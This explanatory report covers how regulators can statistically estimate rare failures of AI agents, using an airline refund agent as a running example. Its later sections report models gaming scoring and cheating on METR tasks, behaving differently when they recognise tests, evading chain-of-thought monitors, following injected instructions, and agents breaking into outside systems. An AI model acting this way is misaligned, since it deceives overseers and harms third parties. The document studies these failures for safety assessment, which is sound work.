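Even a test with 29,960 independent and correctly judged tasks can give the wrong result if the tasks differ from the agent's real work. Suppose an agent's only serious failures are on group bookings, where it makes an unauthorised transaction 2% of the time. If group bookings are 1% of real requests, the overall rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. But if group bookings are 0.1% of the test, the agent will get about 30 and has a 55% chance of handling them all without a serious failure.

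If the airline knows that group bookings are risky, it can test them separately and weight the result by their share of real requests. It can't do this for a difference that nobody has noticed. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another.

The agent must also stay the same. If the airline handles 10,000 tasks a month and updates the agent every month, no version will complete 29,960 tasks in use. Adding the months together assumes that the updates didn't change how often serious failures happen. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

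An airline may not know when its agent has changed. Many AI applications use another company's language model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the other company may update the model without notice. The airline could require a fixed version in its contract.

Test results from before an update still have some value, but they can only support a limited level of confidence in the new version. If the airline thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has pushed the agent over the limit, it can't be more than 90% confident that the new version complies, however many tasks the old version completed. To reach 95%, it must test the new version or find out what the update changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a greeting would justify less new testing than replacing the language model.

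### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound doesn't use anything the airline knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. A prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely reduces the number of tasks needed by only one. A more favourable prior can reduce it greatly, but few people could justify a precise probability for every possible rate.

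Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only part of a prior. The airline might say that it is 90% sure, before the test, that the agent's rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, and the other 10% just above the legal limit, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to get through the test. After n tasks without a serious failure, the confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least

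θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence (90%), ε is the rate it refers to (1 in 100,000) and L is the legal limit (1 in 10,000). The number of tasks needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence, the airline needs about 72% fewer tasks than the 29,960 required by the zero-failure bound. With 50%, it needs slightly more than 29,960. The 95% also means something different in each method. The zero-failure method gives a bound that covers the true failure rate in at least 95% of repetitions, while the Bayesian figure is how strongly someone should believe that this agent complies, given the prior.

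The last row shows that a company could avoid all testing by claiming 95% prior confidence, so the regulator must examine the reasons for that claim as closely as it examines the test. Suitable evidence includes the record of similar products, the quality of the development work and checks on other safeguards. It can't include the test results, because that would count them twice.

It would be hard to justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for a language model alone. That confidence is easier to justify if a separate, ordinary program blocks unconfirmed refunds, because engineers can inspect that program line by line.

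A long record of earlier versions could also support the claim. An airline that handles 10,000 tasks a day would need about 30 days to complete the 300,000 failure-free tasks that would show one version's failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. If 29 versions in a row met that standard, the zero-failure formula would support roughly 90% confidence that the next one would too, provided that it was developed in the same way and that someone would have noticed any serious failures.

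One serious failure during the test invalidates this argument. The airline said only that the rate was probably at most 1 in 100,000, so under the least favourable prior, that 90% could all be assigned to a rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. The argument could survive a failure only if the airline had stated beforehand how low the rate could plausibly be.

Even with a favourable prior, the strictest limits require an impractical amount of testing. Someone who was 90% sure that an aircraft system failed no more than once in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95 years on a thousand machines, to be 95% sure that it met a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Strigini remarks that writing out a formal argument of this kind can show that a claim is outlandish, and that proving a similar claim usually requires making it more modest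 and finding the evidence the argument requires.

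## Can failures that never appeared in testing be forecast?

An agent that makes a certain mistake once in a million tasks has a 97% chance of completing 30,000 test tasks without making it. In ten million tasks it will make the mistake about ten times, and the chance that it never does is less than 1 in 20,000. After a test with no failures, the zero-failure bound would put this agent's failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That is correct, but the bound is a hundred times the actual rate and provides no information about what the mistake might be. Researchers have tried to learn more by looking for near misses, making rare failures happen more often in tests, and counting the kinds of failure that have appeared only once.

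### Extrapolating from near misses

A test normally records only whether the system failed. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer may have had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of getting a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that didn't appear in the test. Their method has four steps.

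1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should reach the highest score, and about one in 100 should reach the tenth highest. Plot the logarithm of this share, S, against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
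4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The fitted line is

log S = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find Q(n), the score that one query in n reaches, set S to 1/n. Then −log n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version above.

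Suppose the airline scores 1,000 customer requests by the chance that its agent makes a serious unauthorised transaction. The tenth most dangerous request has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. Then a is about −4.5 and b is about −15.6. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies log p by 0.6, which gives these forecasts.

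| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be over 99%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β) when x is large, where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this share, plotted against x, is then close to a straight line with slope −1/β. An agent's scores may instead follow one of the other two patterns. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with training,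 where a model's errors shrink along a similar line as computation increases.

Estimating p can take more computation than an ordinary test. To measure a 1 in 100,000 chance by repetition, the airline would have to run a single request several hundred thousand times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and reading the model's probability of writing it, which takes a single calculation. The airline could similarly read the probability that its agent calls the refund tool before the customer has confirmed. This would miss failures that start some other way, such as when the agent describes the refund wrongly and then asks for confirmation.

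### Worst query, frequency and total

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p among n queries. In the airline's example, it is 8.3% for 100,000 requests.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level. The airline's line reaches 50% at about one request in 32 million.
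- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each of n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 requests had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the worst-query risk would be 0.01% and no request would fail routinely, but the aggregate risk would be 63%. Worst-query risk matters most if an attacker can find the most dangerous request and send it repeatedly.

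The legal limit on the airline's agent applies to a fourth quantity, the average of p over all requests. If the line in the example holds, this average is about 0.09 per 10,000 tasks, well within the limit, although the aggregate risk for 100,000 requests is still about 58%. Nearly nine-tenths of the average comes from requests more dangerous than any the airline is likely to have tested, so the agent's apparent compliance depends almost entirely on the extrapolation.

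### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated a small sample of the requests as the test and a larger one as deployment, then compared the forecast with the results from the larger sample. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models, each before and after safety training.

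When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

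| Forecast quantity | Average error of the line | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the worst-query forecasts had errors of at most 1 and the average was 1.7, the rest missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A regulator could not treat a single forecast from this method as a measurement of risk, even though most forecasts were reasonably close.

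The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. When they combined ten questions at a time, however, the two methods did about equally well. Answering a multiple-choice question is also quite different from taking an action, such as moving a customer's money.

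None of these forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because the researchers needed real results to compare them with. Jones and colleagues think extending the line to billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation. But a line fitted to ten points becomes less certain the further it extends, and the method doesn't give a margin of error. The deployment requests also came from the same source as the test requests.

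### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real messages sent to a chatbot and marked as toxic. They scored each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 messages to 2,050 gave a probability about 60 times too low.

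They trace the error to several causes. One is chance, which tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Another cause is curvature, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction if the highest scores bend away from the line.

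The third cause is the most serious for a regulator, because it makes forecasts too low and may not show up in the test. Deployment may include a dangerous kind of request that is too rare to appear in a small sample. Suppose one airline request in 5,000 concerns a child travelling alone, and the agent has a 50% chance of making an unauthorised transaction on each of these. A sample of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, and the ten highest scores might still lie on a perfect line. Among 100,000 requests, about 20 will be of this kind. The true worst-query risk will then be at least 50% instead of 8.3%, and these requests alone will bring the agent to its legal limit.

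A better formula can't fix this if common requests carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model instead, so that the line fitted to a small sample predicts the highest scores in a large one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. They trained only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and the training needs many scored examples of the rare requests.

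A model can become easier to forecast partly because it has become less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without a rule against raising its risk, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to estimate small probabilities without extrapolating. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this for a single request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that distinguishes them, and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful response x by

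(probability that the original model writes x) / (probability that the unsafe copy writes x)

and averaging over all the samples, with harmless responses counting as zero. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy once in ten. In 500 samples, the copy gives about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful response 95% of the time.

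The copy must not differ too much from the original. If it gives harmful answers in words the original would almost never use, most weights will be tiny and a few rare responses will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the copy write only the first few words before the original writes the rest. They choose the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

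The researchers tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Estimates from importance sampling generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

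That comparison is weaker for the rarest responses because the ordinary estimates are uncertain. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 10,000. If the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000, the samples will often include no harmful responses to compare with. The method also relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful, and it requires access to the model's internal workings, which an airline that rents its model from another company won't have.

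Small changes in wording had a large effect. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one discriminatory request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Even an exact estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of the risk when another customer words the same request differently.

Jones and colleagues' method could use these estimates instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction by using 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the response to new requests.

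Their method keeps the request fixed and looks for rare responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead look for the rare requests that cause failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that mistakes clustered around certain values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program identifies which values accompany failures, samples those values more often, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. In the best case, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many runs to produce an equally precise estimate.

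The airline could do the same with currencies, fare types and refund amounts. However, the program can concentrate on failures only after it has found some, so if its first samples contain none, it continues to sample at random. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. The failure rates they estimated precisely were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is barely as rare as the airline's limit.

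Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare event in stages and need only the model's responses. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which wastes computing time. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. By varying these prompts, they built a new set whose responses all passed that length, and again kept the longest tenth. After three such steps, 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

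0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts, among which ordinary sampling would have found about one such response.

Staged sampling needs a scale that ranks successes by how close they came to failure. Response length provides one, but an unauthorised refund either happens or doesn't, so the airline would need a substitute, such as the number of safeguards the agent skipped. The estimate also depends on which prompts count as typical. Eshra and colleagues drew random strings of tokens based on the vocabulary of a second model, and changing that second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They present the results as a way to compare models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

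Engineers and physicists have long used importance sampling and staged sampling, and other groups are adapting them too. For example, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to the readability of text from a small model trained on children's stories.

### A forecast checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would misbehave with what happened when people used them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used automated graders to measure how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new responses, and treated these rates as forecasts. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations.

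The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a way of gaming the scoring used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

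An error of this size could reverse a regulator's decision. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, like the airline's, the forecast would be well below the limit, while the real rate would be more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. For a failure that never appears in the simulated conversations, the method adds nothing to the zero-failure bound.

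### Kinds of failure nobody has listed

Someone must decide what to look for before any of these methods can forecast a failure. An airline that measures the chance of its agent issuing unauthorised refunds will not learn whether the agent occasionally reads one customer's address to another. Williams and colleagues partly address this by having an automated auditor search the simulated responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, though it can only find those that occur in the sample. They report that this audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

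Statisticians can estimate how much remains to be found without knowing what it is. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times and sort its failures into kinds. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Kinds that appeared many times don't affect this estimate.

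This works because, if the 10,000 runs were shuffled, the last one would show a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 only if it were one of the 12 runs that showed a kind seen once. The probability of that is 12 in 10,000. The next run has almost the same chance of showing a new kind of failure, since it follows 10,000 runs instead of 9,999. The estimate is uncertain because 12 is a small count, and a true chance of 0.05% or 0.2% would not be surprising.

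Software testers use this estimate in fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find security flaws. *STADS* ("Software Testing as Species Discovery", 2018) compares the tester to an ecologist counting species. The species can be paths through the program, whether or not they contain a flaw. If a new flaw can appear only on a new path, the chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new flaw. The tester can therefore calculate a bound even if no flaw has appeared yet.

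The airline could count sequences of actions in the same way, such as "find booking, check identity, issue refund". The bound would fail if a new kind of failure could occur in a sequence already seen. For example, an agent may take the same steps whether it refunds the right customer or the wrong one, and a count of sequences would not distinguish the two cases.

The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. If the 12 single failures were all wrong refunds, each in a different currency, the tester could treat them as one kind seen 12 times. The estimate would then be zero, although the agent would be no safer. A regulator would have to fix the categories before the test, since a company could otherwise lower its estimate by merging categories afterwards.

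Good–Turing estimates don't measure severity. The 0.12% could be misspelt names or emptied bank accounts. It is 12 times the airline's limit of 0.01%, but that limit covers only serious unauthorised transactions. If more than one in 12 of the new failures were of that type, they alone would exceed the limit. The failures already seen may be a poor guide to this proportion, because developers tend to look hardest for the serious failures they can imagine.

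The estimate also assumes that later runs come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the airline gave its agent a tool for booking hotels, it could learn little from the 12 single failures about mistakes with hotels. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes a similar point about security: the estimate covers only attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. It suggests that certification companies set thresholds for the remaining risk, and that each certificate state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. For the airline, those conditions would include the version of the agent, the tools it could use, the source of the test requests and the categories of failure.

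## Why can a system behave differently after testing?

Every forecast from a test assumes that later tasks will come from the same source as the test tasks and that the system will not change. After release, customers make new requests, companies add tools and update models, and attackers look for weaknesses. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a change in the mix of inputs or conditions. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested, which further complicates forecasts.

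### Different users and tasks

An agent's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of task, weighted by how common each kind is:

failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of tasks of the first kind, and r₁ is the agent's failure rate on them. If no kind of task becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, and the agent handles each kind as well as before, the overall failure rate can rise by a factor of at most c. An airline whose agent had a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 in the test would stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as no kind of request became more than five times as common. This bound doesn't cover kinds of task that were missing from the test.

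OpenAI measured how much a change in conversations matters for one product. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, and others that people had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The difference was fairly small. If the simulation had matched the live system in every other way, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But the study compared two versions of the same chatbot and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. An airline that moved its agent from holiday bookings to corporate travel could see a larger shift.

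### New tools, memory and permissions

An unchanged model can behave very differently when the instructions or software around it change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of four models on tasks in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI tested each model with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often the models made unauthorised transactions.

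| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't estimate ordinary use. But the policy cut Sol's rate to a fifth. If an airline tested its agent with such a policy and later shortened the instructions to save money, it could lose most of that protection. The policy also changes how the models compare. Astra's rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy, but barely lower than Terra's with it.

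Memory and reference documents can cause failures even when every part of a system works. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An airline's AI agent with a memory could similarly treat a customer's approval from March as approval for a new charge in June. A test that began each task with an empty memory would not reveal that mistake.

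### Model updates

An update can change how often a model misbehaves, and OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts predicted such changes poorly. Across several releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The usual tests correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in only seven of them, about as many as expected by chance, while simulated deployment did so in 12.

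An update can also make monitoring less dependable. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. However, OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI has seen this mostly under such instructions, and Astra broke fewer rules overall. Even so, a lack of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

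### People who adapt to the system

The factor c is hard to bound when people choose requests to exploit the agent's failures. If one customer finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund and posts it online, a request that used to appear once in 100,000 tasks could arrive hundreds of times a day.

Attackers deliberately try to make systems behave differently than they did in testing. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could make OpenAI's models take harmful actions, including unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Gray Swan drew the attacks from a fixed collection, so the results don't cover attacks that people invent after release. OpenAI also tests its models against automated attackers that adjust their approach after each reply, and counts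 a model as safe only if it withstands every attempt. These tests give some evidence about how the models handle attacks that adapt, but only attacks from the automated attackers OpenAI has built.

Ordinary users may adapt less. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several replies in each conversation did not make their forecasts much better than simulating only the next one, which leaves out any adjustment between user and model. The airline's own staff could be a bigger concern. After approving a thousand correct refunds, a reviewer may look less carefully at the next one, so a check that worked during a trial may stop catching errors.

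### Agents that interact

Companies usually test agents one at a time, but agents increasingly pass work to each other. Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable. One agent summarises this as "customer wants refund", and another pays the refund. Each agent has done its own task reasonably well. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which lengthening some chains of command led to more unauthorised actions, even as the agents completed more tasks. Agents built on the same model also tended to fail together.

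Agents that work for different people can influence each other too. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent on a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are not typical. But it acknowledges that its measurements miss communication between agents working for the same user in its coding software, a behaviour it had already noticed internally.

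### Models that recognise a test

A language model may infer from the wording or setting of a task that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, its failure rate depends on how often it makes this inference:

failure rate = q × f_test + (1 − q) × f_real

where q is the share of tasks that the model takes for tests, f_test is its failure rate on those tasks, and f_real is its failure rate on the rest.

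Suppose the airline's agent makes no serious unauthorised transactions when it classifies a task as a test, and one per 1,000 tasks otherwise. If it recognises 95% of test tasks and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate of serious unauthorised transactions is 0.5 per 10,000 tasks in the test and 9.5 per 10,000 in use. It would pass the test, but its rate in use would be almost ten times the limit. Running more test tasks would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 rate. If the agent recognised every test task, the results would contain no information about f_real.

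Gaps this large between tests and real use do occur. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026).

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a test by asking it, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity, but these methods often give conflicting results. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or real use. Their scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. The models can therefore recognise tests when asked, but the study doesn't show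 how often they consider the question unprompted.

Models vary widely in how often they remark, unprompted, on being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

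A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognize tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe how the UK's AI Security Institute compared two successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. A regulator who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition had fallen by about four-fifths, when the models' answers suggested it had more than tripled.

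Internal activity also suggests that models often recognise tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity clearly indicated awareness in 6.8% of conversation turns in the main behavioural test, but the model mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those turns. Reports on later models make similar observations but do not settle how common this is. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized", and its card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model said it recognised tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

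These internal signals are more useful for comparing groups of prompts than for judging a single conversation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones internally. Donnelly and colleagues studied a harder case, in which they trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then used three families of methods to try to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared, and none consistently did better than chance.

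It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Other research that Donnelly and colleagues also cite found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognition, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The passage adds that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, which it would then also do with real users. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour. Recognition could also make test results too pessimistic, because a model may behave worse when it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

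Even if recognising a test has only a modest average effect on a system's behaviour, that effect can still matter when the limit is 1 in 10,000. In the airline example, the agent behaves identically on 99.9% of tasks whether or not it recognises the test, but its behaviour on the remaining 0.1% determines whether it complies with the limit.

Tests that resemble real use reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as real ones. However, OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe failures, because its simulations represent only failures common enough to appear in current traffic. A regulator who wants evidence about a rare failure may therefore have to choose between a realistic test that seldom provokes it and a targeted test that the model can recognise.

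### Disagreement about what counts as success

Sometimes a test captures the behaviour, but the result depends on how the testers score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

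| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Under the usual method, the estimate ranges from 5 to 40 hours because of sampling error. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than six times the top of that range, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

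The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might count some of the cheating as evidence of skill. The airline would count it as failure, since an agent that completes a refund by getting around a control has done what the law is meant to prevent. How often a model cheats also depends on the setting. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects the rate, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

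METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could then mean either that a model had improved or that the monitoring no longer worked.

Other failures in 2026 fell outside what the tests were designed to count. Agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems, in some cases during tests of their abilities. Those tests measured whether an agent could solve an exercise, not whether it harmed a company outside the test. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face surprised even specialists, and one of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised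 me*.

Legal definitions had a similar gap. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that none of these incidents clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in US state laws. The EU's AI Act also may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, although the company did so. A regulator who counted only reportable incidents could have recorded no failures that year.

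### Models that nobody has built yet

A regulator may also want to know what the next model will be able to do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these jumps. The legal scholar Kolt, writing when this view was common, compared them to water freezing.

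Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. Even if the chance of getting each step right rises steadily with model size, the score for the whole task can seem to jump.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
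| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who had measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming. This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, but regulators still have a problem. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps does no damage until the model can complete all ten, so the danger could still rise quickly. Measuring single steps also gives warning only if someone knows which steps to measure.

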